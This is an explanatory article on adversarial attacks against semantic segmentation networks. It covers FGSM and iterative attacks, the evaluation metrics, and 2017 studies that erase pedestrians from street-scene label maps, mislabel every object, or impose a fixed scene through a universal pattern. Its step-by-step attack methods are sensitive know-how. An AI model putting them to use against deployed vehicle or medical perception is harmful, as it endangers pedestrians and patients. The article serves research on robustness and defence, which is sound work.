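# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation models

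## Pixel labels, their scores and small perturbations

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image a class from a fixed list, such as road, pedestrian or tumour. The result is a label map, an image of the same size in which each pixel holds a class instead of a colour. Automated vehicles and robots use label maps to find the edges of drivable ground and the objects on it, and medical software uses them to outline organs and lesions. Neural networks have been the dominant method since the mid-2010s, but an attacker can make a network mislabel most of an image, or only a chosen part of it, by adding a faint pattern computed for this purpose. The pattern is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

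### From an image to a label map

Most segmentation networks are converted image classifiers. A classifier passes the image through a stack of layers, most of them convolutions, which slide small grids of learned numbers (filters) across the previous layer's output and compute a weighted sum at each position. Its last layers combine the results into one list of scores for the whole image, with one score per class. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) turned those last layers into convolutions too, so the network produces a grid with a separate list of scores at each position. The grid is coarser than the image (in the basic version, one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction), and the network enlarges it to full size by interpolation.

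A function called softmax then converts the scores at each pixel into probabilities that add up to one, and the pixel's label is the class with the highest probability. For a 1024 × 512 pixel image and 19 classes, this produces about ten million probabilities and 524,288 labels.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, called the loss. At a single pixel the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6; there is no upper limit. For the whole image, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, take the average over all N pixels:

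L(x, y) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

Here x is the image, yᵢ is the correct class of pixel i, and pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the network assigns to that class at that pixel. *DeepLab* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2016), a widely used family of segmentation networks, sums the pixel losses instead of averaging them, which only multiplies the loss for a given image by a constant. Both versions give every labelled pixel the same weight, whether it belongs to a child or to the sky.

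During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of this loss, which is its slope with respect to each of the network's learned numbers (the weights), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and change the pixels to increase the loss.

### Scoring a label map

The simplest score is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly. Its drawback is that a few large classes can decide it. The standard alternative starts from the intersection over union (IoU) of one class, which is the overlap between the predicted region and the true region divided by the area that the two cover together:

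IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP (true positives) is the number of pixels of that class that the network labels correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of pixels it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN (false negatives) is the number of pixels of the class that it assigns to other classes. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes.

Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels. A network labels them all correctly until an attack makes it label every pedestrian pixel as road. Pixel accuracy is still 90%. Road now has 90 true positives and 10 false positives, so its IoU is 0.9. Pedestrian has no true positives and 10 false negatives, so its IoU is 0, and the mIoU is 0.45. For a test set, researchers normally pool the pixel counts from all the images before calculating each class's IoU.

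The gap between the two scores is wide even without an attack. The best network of Long and colleagues, FCN-8s, reached 90.3% pixel accuracy on a set of ordinary photographs but an mIoU of only 62.7%. To compare attacks on different networks, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) uses the IoU ratio, which is a network's mIoU on attacked images divided by its mIoU on clean ones. In the 100-pixel example the ratio is 0.45 / 1 = 0.45. The ratio makes networks with different clean scores comparable, but it doesn't show how well they perform under attack. A network that falls from 80% to 40% and one that falls from 60% to 30% both have a ratio of 0.5, though the first still produces the better label map. Arnab and colleagues found that the ratio and the plain mIoU usually ranked their networks in the same order.

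Even mIoU can understate attacks that matter for safety. It counts pixels, so a pedestrian close to the camera contributes far more to the pedestrian class's score than one fifty metres away, and an attack that erased only distant pedestrians would barely lower that score. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, saw the same problem in ordinary evaluation and proposed a second score that gives more weight to the pixels of small objects.

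Three collections of hand-labelled images carry most of the experiments:

- Pascal VOC consists of photographs from the website Flickr. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, count 2,913 training and validation images with pixel labels for 20 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to sofas; everything else is "background".
- Cityscapes consists of street scenes that a car-mounted camera recorded, mostly in German cities. It has 5,000 finely labelled images (2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing) and 19 classes that count towards the score.
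- ADE20K covers indoor and outdoor scenes of every sort. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, describe 20,210 training and 2,000 validation images, with a benchmark of 150 classes.

The same score means different things on different datasets. FCN-8s scores 62.7% mIoU on Pascal VOC but 29.4% on ADE20K, where the many small and rare classes pull the average down. For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues built a single label map from the most frequent class at each position in the training images and used it as the prediction for every test image. It scored roughly 10% mIoU. A network that an attack has pushed down to 10% on Cityscapes is therefore doing about as well as a method that ignores the input image.

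### The parts of a segmentation network

Researchers call the converted classifier at the core of a segmentation network its backbone. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers with learned weights, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. ResNet is usually much deeper (101 layers in a common version), and its layers are grouped into blocks, each with a residual connection that adds the block's input to its output. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* writes this as y = F(x) + x, so the layers inside the block only need to learn the correction F. Chen and colleagues tried both backbones in DeepLab, and their simplest ResNet-101 version scored 68.7% mIoU on Pascal VOC, against 65.8% for a VGG-16 version.

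Skip connections carry fine detail from early layers past the middle of the network to its output, where the network combines it with the coarse scores of the last layer. Long and colleagues added them because a grid with one cell per 32 pixels blurs every outline. Their FCN-8s also uses layers with one cell per 16 and per 8 pixels, which raised mIoU from 59.4% to 62.7%.

Most of the other parts exist to supply context, the information from distant parts of the image that a network uses to label a pixel. In *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) give the example of an FCN that labelled a boat on a river as a car because of its shape. A pixel's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence its label. In deep networks this region can in theory cover the whole image, but Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that the region that affects the label in practice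 is much smaller.

Dilated convolution, called atrous convolution in the DeepLab papers, widens the receptive field without adding weights. It applies the filter's weights to positions that lie some distance apart, so a 3 × 3 filter with a spacing of 12 spans 25 × 25 positions with only nine weights. In *Multi-Scale Context Aggregation by Dilated Convolutions*, Yu and Koltun (2015) stack such layers with spacings of 1, 2 and 4, and the receptive field grows from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 without loss of resolution. Three ordinary 3 × 3 layers would reach only 7 × 7. According to the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023), many later networks adopted the technique.

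Pyramid pooling summarises the image at several scales. Zhao and colleagues average the features (the numbers that a layer computes at each position) over the whole image and over the cells of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 grids, then attach the averages to the local features at every position. Their network, PSPNet, reached 41.7% mIoU on ADE20K with this module and 37.2% without it. DeepLab uses a related method, atrous spatial pyramid pooling (ASPP), which runs several dilated convolutions with different spacings in parallel.

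Attention, the central operation of the newer transformer networks, computes the features at each position as a weighted average of features from all positions. The network computes these weights from each image, whereas a filter's weights are fixed after training. A change to the image can therefore alter both the features being averaged and their weights.

Some networks also process the image at more than one size. The multiscale version of DeepLab runs copies of the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its original size through parallel branches that share weights, and keeps the highest score for each class at each position.

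The last component, the conditional random field (CRF), cleans up the labels. It assigns a penalty to every possible label map and searches for a map with a low penalty. One part of the penalty is high where a label disagrees with the network's probabilities. The other part is added when pixels that are close together and similar in colour have different labels, which removes stray specks and moves the borders between labels towards visible edges. In DeepLab, the CRF is a separate step after the network has finished. Zheng, Jayasumana and colleagues (2015), in *Conditional Random Fields as Recurrent Neural Networks*, rewrote the CRF's calculation as a series of network layers, so gradients can pass through it both in training and in an attack.

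### What the attacker may change, know and want

A claim that an attack succeeds or that a network withstands it means little without a threat model, which defines what the attacker can change, what they know and what they want to achieve.

The usual limit on the change is a perturbation budget, ε. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values, for red, green and blue, each on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of ε = 8 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, and all of them can change by the full 8 at once. Many papers rescale colours to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031. Arnab and colleagues tested budgets from 0.25 to 32. They reported that perturbations become visible at about 4, and they stopped at 32 because the pattern is conspicuous at that size. A change of 0.25 is smaller than the step between two neighbouring levels,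 so it exists only in the numbers fed to the network, because an ordinary 8-bit image file would round it away.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute exact gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks the weights and cannot. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of black-box attack. The attacker can send the network many slightly different images and use its outputs to find a perturbation, or can compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Assuming white-box access is reasonable because research groups publish the weights of many segmentation networks, and because a network that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less.

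An untargeted attack aims for any wrong labels, while a targeted attack aims for labels the attacker chose in advance. Segmentation allows many more possible targets than classification because the target is an entire label map. This map may show an unrelated scene, or it may match the network's normal output except that the pedestrians are missing.

### One input, half a million labels

Arnab and colleagues trace the early work on adversarial examples to spam filters and malware detectors. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. These systems all give one answer per input, so an attack either works or fails. But a segmentation network labels each pixel, so an attack can work on 3% of the pixels or 97%, and its measured success depends on which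 score the researcher picks.

Segmentation also changes the attacker's task. A classifier such as AlexNet takes an image of 227 × 227 pixels, so the attacker can alter about 155,000 colour values to change a single label. A segmentation network with one label per pixel has only three colour values for each label, and the attacker cannot use them to change each label separately, because the receptive fields of neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely. Metzen and colleagues pointed out that a change that moves one pixel's prediction towards the attacker's goal may therefore move another's away from it. They thought it likely that this leaves fewer workable perturbations than in classification.

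The number of labels overstates the difficulty of an attack, though, because neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object and tend to change class together. The attacker therefore has far fewer than half a million separate decisions to overturn. A pixel's label can also depend on colour values far away, so an attacker may be able to change it without altering the pixel itself, an option that doesn't exist when the whole image has only one label.

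## How a gradient-sign attack is computed for a whole label map

Most attacks on segmentation networks build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a method for attacking image classifiers. FGSM computes one gradient and then, in a single step, moves every colour value in the image up or down by the maximum allowed amount, ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from the idea that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Earlier attacks used a general-purpose optimiser and took several minutes each, according to Arnab and colleagues.

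### Why the best single step uses only signs

A linear score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker changes each input xᵢ by some amount ηᵢ, the score changes by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

The budget limits each ηᵢ separately to between −ε and ε, so the attacker can maximise each term independently. Term i is largest, at ε|wᵢ|, when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

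With 10,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.001 and a budget of ε = 2, a gradient-sign attack raises the score by 0.002 per input on average, or 20 in total. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and the sum's typical size grows with √n rather than n, where n is the number of inputs. If all the weights are equally large, that typical size is 0.002 × √10,000 = 0.2, a hundredth of the gradient-sign attack's effect, even though both perturbations change every input by exactly 2.

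Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a similar ratio holds for many nonlinear classifiers. Random noise has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the decision boundary, the surface that separates two classes in the space of all images, is nearly flat. Their measurements on deep image classifiers agreed well with the formula. A 1024 × 512 colour image has about 1.57 million inputs, which would make the factor about 1,250. A network can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on a much fainter computed pattern.

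The loss of a deep network is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to a given image it behaves roughly like one:

L(x + η, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to colour value i, and the slopes together form the gradient, ∇ₓL. They take the place of the weights in the linear score, so the best step is η = ε · sign(∇ₓL), which is FGSM. Colour values with slopes of 0.5 and 0.00001 both move by ε, because the attacker gains nothing by moving one by less. Under a limit on the total squared change, changing one value less would allow another to change more, and the best step would be proportional to the gradient.

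FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which converts a single linear score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images attacked with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 64 levels. A change that large would ruin a photograph, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. At the same budget, a multi-layer network trained on digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training it on images with random noise of +ε or −ε at each pixel only reduced that error rate to 86.2%, as one would expect if random noise almost never points in the damaging direction.

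### From half a million losses to one gradient

The attack needs a single number to differentiate, and for a label map it gets one by adding the pixel losses together:

1. Run the network on the image to obtain a probability for every class at every pixel.
2. Compare these probabilities with a label map y and compute the cross-entropy at each pixel.
3. Sum the pixel losses, or average them.
4. Backpropagate the result through the network to the image, which gives one slope for each colour value.
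5. Replace each slope by its sign, multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
6. Clip any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 255.

For a 1024 × 512 RGB image, the attack computes a loss at each pixel, adds the losses together, and then computes the derivative of the total with respect to each of the 1,572,864 input values. The whole attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

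The label map in step 2 can be the hand-labelled one or the network's own prediction on the clean image. As Metzen and colleagues point out, a real attacker has no hand-labelled map of the scene. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a second reason to prefer predictions. When they trained an image classifier on FGSM examples, it became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They believe a one-step perturbation computed from the true label is so regular that the classifier learned to identify the label from it, and they recommend using the most likely predicted class instead. The sum leaves out pixels without a valid label. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which tests networks that mark what has changed between two aerial or satellite images, excludes such pixels from both the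 attack and the score.

Whether step 3 takes a sum or an average makes no difference to FGSM, because a constant factor leaves every sign as it was.

In step 4, one backward pass gives the combined effect of each colour value on all the pixel losses, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attacker doesn't have to compute half a million gradients separately. The pass begins at the class scores, before softmax, where the slope of a pixel's cross-entropy is p − 1 for the class in y and p for every other class, with p being that class's probability. A pixel with a probability of 0.99 for its class in y has a slope of −0.01 on that class's score, while one with a probability of 0.5 has a slope of −0.5. Confidently correct pixels therefore have little influence on the total, and later attacks correct this imbalance by reweighting the pixels.

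The slopes pass back from the scores through the layers and add up wherever receptive fields overlap. Suppose a colour value affects only three pixels, and raising it by one level would change their losses by +0.3, +0.2 and −0.4. The sum is +0.1, so FGSM raises the value by ε, even though this makes the third pixel's label harder to change. In a network such as PSPNet, which averages features over the entire image, the sum for one colour value can include contributions from every pixel in the label map. The attacker gets one sign per colour value, which is the best compromise under the linear approximation but may be a poor one for many individual pixels.

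### The four early variants

FGSM is untargeted, so the attacker has no say in what replaces the labels in y. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found this unsatisfying on ImageNet, a photograph collection with so many similar classes that an attack may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. They aimed instead at the class that the network considered least likely for the clean image, which usually has nothing to do with the true one. They also replaced the single step with a series of small ones. Combining the two choices gives the four attacks that Arnab and colleagues ran on segmentation networks, where "ll" stands for "least likely":

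| Attack | Update |
|---|---|
| FGSM | x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) |
| FGSM ll | x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, z)) |
| Iterative FGSM | x₀ = x; xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))} |
| Iterative FGSM ll | x₀ = x; xₜ₊₁ = Clip{xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, z))} |

Here x′ is the attacked image, xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and z is the target label map. The targeted attacks have a minus sign because lowering the loss for z raises the probability of the labels in z.

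In segmentation each pixel has its own least likely class, so a target map z made of these classes may not look like any real scene. The attack can also use any other map as z. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) noted in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* that the least-likely method accepts any target despite its name. They extended it from a single label to a whole map by putting the map into the loss, which requires no other change to the update.

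The Clip function keeps the image within the budget and within the range of valid colours. For a colour value that started at x and has moved to x′, the formula is

Clip{x′} = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

With ε = 8, a value that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 3 must stay between 0 and 11. A one-step attack never exceeds this budget, so it only needs to clip values to the range 0 to 255. An iterative attack could drift further with each step, so it clips after every step. Clipping each value separately gives the permitted image nearest to the unclipped one, an operation called projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore identified the iterative attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. "Basic iterative method", "I-FGSM" and "iterative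 FGSM" are other names for essentially the same procedure, although the early versions started from the clean image and PGD in later papers often starts from a random point within the budget.

### What iteration adds

According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. In a deep network, the gradient varies. Suppose, for example, that changing one colour value by η changes the loss by 0.5η − 0.1η². The slope at the start is +0.5, so FGSM with ε = 8 raises the value by 8. This changes the loss by 4 − 6.4 = −2.4, so the attack improves the network's answer. An iterative attack with steps of 1 raises the value until the change reaches 3, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 2 and 3. At both values, the loss is 0.6 higher than at the start.

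Real networks vary widely in how close to linear they are. Goodfellow and colleagues had reason to expect them to be nearly linear, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for most networks of that kind, since they are close to linear over large regions of the input space. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. But both proofs assume random weights, and training can quickly make a network less linear. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measures how well the gradients at different points within the budget agree in direction, on a scale where 1 means a linear loss and 0 means unrelated gradients. While a classifier of small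 photographs was training on FGSM examples, this figure fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass through the data.

Tests on ordinary ImageNet classifiers show the same limit. When Kurakin and colleagues increased ε from 2 to 32, the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69%, although under the linear approximation the loss should have risen 16 times as much. A larger ε only moves the image further in the one direction FGSM computes, past the region where the gradient is informative. The one-step least-likely attack also improved little, with classifier accuracy at 30.8% for ε = 2 and 29.5% for ε = 16. Under the iterative least-likely attack, accuracy fell from 23.3% to 0.7% over the same range. Iteration helped the untargeted attack much less, leaving accuracy at 25.9% for ε = 16, so part of the gain came from having a fixed target.

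Sharp bends in the loss near the clean image can make even the first gradient misleading. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a remedy by Tramèr and colleagues that needs little extra computation. The attacker first changes every value in the image by a small random amount, then computes the gradient and uses the rest of the perturbation budget for the gradient step. This strengthened the one-step attack on every model they tried.

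Mądry and colleagues searched the space within the budget more thoroughly by restarting PGD from up to 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses, and the loss stopped rising after a few steps. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, so under the linear approximation they would have lowered the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and the quick levelling-off, at least, did not carry over to segmentation. PGD often needs hundreds of steps to attack a segmentation model when the loss is averaged over all pixels, according to Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*.

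### How many steps

The early segmentation studies took far fewer. They adopted a rule that Kurakin and colleagues had set for ImageNet, with a step size of α = 1 and the number of steps equal to

min(ε + 4, 1.25ε)

At ε = 8 the two expressions are 12 and 10, so the attack takes 10 steps. At ε = 32 they are 36 and 40, so it takes 36. Both are 20 at ε = 16. Kurakin and colleagues chose the rule heuristically, to allow enough steps for a colour value to change by the full ε while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

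The number of steps leaves little room for correcting mistakes. A value that has to end up 8 levels from where it started needs eight steps in the right direction, plus one more to undo each step in the wrong direction. With 10 steps, it can therefore take one wrong step and still get there. With 36 steps and a budget of 32, a value can take two wrong steps and still move the full 32 levels.

The rule breaks down for small budgets. Arnab and colleagues rounded 1.25ε up to set the number of steps, so at ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.5 their iterative attack took a single step of size 1, which Clip cut back to the budget. This is equivalent to FGSM, and their results for the two untargeted attacks at these budgets are identical for every network. At ε = 1 the rule gives two steps. The first takes a colour value to the edge of the budget, and the second either leaves it there or, if the sign of the slope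 has changed, returns it to its original level. Many values may therefore end up unchanged, which probably explains why the two-step attack was weaker than FGSM on eight of the nine networks tested on Pascal VOC. On Cityscapes it was stronger than FGSM for all six networks. From ε = 4 upwards, the iterative attack was stronger on every Pascal VOC network.

Smaller steps avoid the problem. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* uses ε = 2 with ten steps of half a level each. Four steps are enough to reach the edge, which leaves six for corrections. The early rule would have allowed three steps in total. Matyasko and colleagues use 300 steps from a random starting point, with a step size that adapts when progress stalls. An attack of that length takes 30 times as much computation as the ten-step attack of the early studies at ε = 8.

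## The first attacks of 2017

In 2017, four papers extended adversarial attacks from image classification to semantic segmentation. All four assume a white-box attacker who uses the model's gradients. They differ mainly in the attacker's goal: removing pedestrians from the predicted map while leaving the rest unchanged, mislabelling every object, producing the same fixed map for any input image, or lowering the model's segmentation score.

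### Erasing pedestrians from a street scene

Fischer and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch and the University of Freiburg, set out to hide people from a network that labels street scenes while keeping the rest of the label map normal. In the target map, each pixel that the network had labelled "person" takes the label of the nearest pixel with a different label. A pedestrian's legs might become pavement, and the head might become part of a building. All other pixels keep the label that the network gave them on the clean image.

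Fischer and colleagues used the iterative targeted method with steps of one level, which takes about 12 steps at ε = 10. They attacked an FCN-8s with a VGG-16 backbone that scored 55.5% mIoU on Cityscapes, with the images reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. At an ε of about 10, over 85% of the person pixels changed class on average, and over 97% of the remaining pixels, the background, kept theirs.

Because the background is so large, preserving 97% of it still leaves many labels changed. If people fill 1% of an image, hiding 85% of their pixels changes about 4,500 labels, while losing 3% of the background changes about 15,600. The percentage also doesn't show where the background errors fall. They would be hard to spot if they were scattered along the borders between regions.

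In a variant, Fischer and colleagues kept the perturbation only on the person pixels and left the rest of the image clean. This still hid most of the person pixels in the example they show, and it preserved the background even at small budgets. It hid fewer people than the full perturbation at small budgets, but about as many at larger ones. They took this as a sign that the part of the perturbation on the people matters most. The test probably understates what such an attacker could do, because they computed the perturbation for the whole image and then cut it down, instead of optimising it for the person pixels from the start. It also doesn't show whether a perturbation that doesn't touch the people at all could hide them.

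### Mislabelling every object

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, had a blunter aim, which was to make as many pixels as possible wrong. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), also works on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, because it can treat each candidate box the way it treats a pixel. For segmentation it runs as follows:

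1. Shuffle the list of classes at random so that no class stays in place, and use the result to assign targets. If "dog" lands on "train", every dog pixel gets the target "train".
2. Find the active set, which is the set of pixels that the network still labels correctly.
3. For each active pixel, subtract the score of the correct class from the score of the target class. Add up the differences and compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the image.
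4. Rescale the gradient so that its largest entry is half a colour level, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the active set is empty or 200 iterations have passed.

In symbols, the update at iteration m is

rₘ = Σ [∇f_target(xₘ) − ∇f_correct(xₘ)], summed over the active pixels

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + (0.5 / max|rₘ|) · rₘ

where f is a pixel's score for a class before softmax, and max|rₘ| is the largest absolute entry of rₘ.

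Several of these choices address problems with an average cross-entropy, such as the weak influence of confidently correct pixels. DAG uses the difference between the raw target and correct scores, which has a slope of +1 on the target score and −1 on the correct score however confident the network is. Confidently classified pixels therefore influence the attack as much as uncertain ones. The active set restricts the attack to pixels that are still classified correctly. Because all the pixels of one class share a target, neighbouring pixels of the same object do not push the perturbation towards different labels.

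A pixel leaves the active set as soon as its label is wrong, even if that label is not its target, and goes back in if its label becomes correct again. The targets only give the attack a direction, and in that sense DAG is closer to an untargeted attack.

DAG also limits the change differently from the gradient-sign attacks. It moves each colour value in proportion to its slope, so a value with a hundredth of the largest slope moves by only 0.005 levels per iteration. It has no budget ε, so 200 iterations could in principle move a colour value by 100 levels. In practice, the attack took an average of 54 iterations on the VGG-16 version of FCN and 32 on a version built on AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier. It failed to converge on fewer than 1% of images. The root-mean-square change for the VGG-16 version was 0.0029 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 0.7 levels per pixel with the three colours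 taken together.

On 736 images from Pascal VOC, the attack lowered the mIoU of the VGG-16 version from 65.49% to 4.09%, and that of the AlexNet version from 48.04% to 3.98%. However, Xie and colleagues did not target pixels whose correct label is "background". Pascal VOC scores 21 classes including background, so a mean of 4.09% corresponds to a total of about 86 points. An IoU of about 86% for background and zero for all 20 object classes would give this mean. The result is therefore compatible with label maps in which every object is wrong but most of the image, being background, is still right.

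To check that the amount of noise alone had not caused the collapse, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each finished perturbation and added the shuffled version to the image. Averaged over three shuffles, the VGG-16 version scored 65.47%, against 65.49% on clean images. Since shuffling keeps the same values, this shows that their arrangement does the damage and that their size alone does almost none, which agrees with the theory that random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. The control doesn't show which feature of the arrangement matters, because shuffling breaks up both the fine texture of the pattern and its alignment with the objects in the picture.

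Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, point out that the published DAG algorithm runs until every pixel is mislabeled, which rarely happens on a dataset like Cityscapes even after hundreds of iterations, while the released code stops at 99%. They also note that DAG adds up gradients until it succeeds and never tries to make the perturbation smaller. DAG therefore overstated how much an image must change for a network to fail almost completely. To mislabel 99% of the pixels of a typical Cityscapes image, DAG needed a largest change of 6.30 levels on one DeepLab network, while the 2022 attack needed 0.24.

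### One pattern for every image

Both attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, which doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know in advance what the camera will see. Metzen and colleagues, the same four researchers who had hidden the pedestrians, therefore looked for a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that fools a network on most images it is added to. Such patterns already existed for image classifiers, but they didn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gave, and the researchers wanted to choose the whole label map.

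Their method extends the iterative targeted attack from one image to m training images:

ξₜ₊₁ = Clip{ξₜ − α · sign((1/m) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(xₖ + ξₜ, zₖ))}

Here ξ is the shared pattern, xₖ is the k-th training image, zₖ is its target map, and Clip keeps the pattern within the budget. Each step computes one gradient per image, averages the gradients, and changes each value in the pattern by one level according to the sign of the average. Sixty steps over the 2,975 Cityscapes training images take 178,500 gradient computations, but the attacker does this only once, and adding the finished pattern to a new image takes almost no computation.

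In one experiment, every image had the same target, the label map of an arbitrary street scene from Mönchengladbach. Metzen and colleagues had a surveillance camera in mind, where an attacker might want the output to keep showing an empty shop during a burglary. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so they tried the harder task of imposing one scene on images of entirely different streets. In another experiment, the pattern had to hide the pedestrians in each image and leave everything else alone, with the nearest-neighbour targets from the earlier paper. The network was an FCN-8s with an mIoU of 64.8%, and the results are for 500 validation images that played no part in computing the pattern:

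| ε | Fixed scene: pixels matching the target | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

Some of the match in the second column would exist without an attack, because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings or trees at the sides. This overlap matters most for the 60.9% at ε = 2 and can hardly account for the 91.0%. In Metzen and colleagues' examples for ε = 10, the output reproduces the target scene almost perfectly.

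The pattern resembles a faint drawing of the target. Where the target map has buildings and fences, the pattern has mostly horizontal and vertical edges, and when the researchers gave the network the pattern alone, it predicted a scene very close to the target. They suggest that the attack may exploit networks' useful learned ability to recognise objects at low contrast, which could let a faint structure in the pattern outweigh a strong one in the photograph. The universal pattern also helps answer the question that the shuffling control left open, because it works without being aligned with the objects in any particular image.

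Three of the four researchers, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, later measured how much larger a universal perturbation must be than one made for a single image. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), they used the same target scene and searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which 95% of pixels matched it. On an FCN-8 network with an mIoU of 49.3%, a universal pattern needed a budget of at most 19.92, while their figures imply that a single-image perturbation needed only about 3. They attribute the gap to the fact that an attacker who knows the image can weaken its existing edges as well as draw new ones, whereas a universal pattern can only add structure.

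#### Weight, cut-off and tiles

Hiding pedestrians was the harder of the two tasks for the method, and it needed some adjustments. With the ordinary loss, the pattern hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels and kept 96% of the background, because the background's many pixels dominated the average. Metzen and colleagues therefore gave the two groups separate weights:

L_ω = (1/N) · [ω · Σ (losses of pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · Σ (losses of background pixels)]

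At ω = 0.5 this is half the ordinary loss, and at ω = 1 the attack ignores the background. If pedestrians fill 1% of the pixels, ω = 0.99 gives pedestrians and background the same total weight. That setting hid 83% of pedestrian pixels and kept 91% of the background. The researchers chose ω = 0.9999, which gives one pedestrian pixel the weight of 9,999 background pixels. This hid 92% of pedestrian pixels but kept 5 percentage points less of the background.

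The cut-off τ keeps pixels that already have their target label from dominating the attack's loss. Cross-entropy continues to fall as such a pixel's target probability rises, so the attack keeps optimizing it. Suppose 1,000 pixels assign a probability of 0.8 to their target and 100 pixels assign only 0.1. The slope on the target score is 0.2 for each pixel in the large group and 0.9 for each in the small one, which gives totals of 200 and 90. Where the two groups require conflicting changes to the image, the larger group can outweigh the smaller one. Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once its target probability exceeds τ = 0.75, which removes the 1,000 pixels from the sum. DAG's active set has a similar purpose but drops a pixel as soon as its label changes, without a safety margin. Many later attacks also skip or give less weight to pixels on which they have already succeeded.

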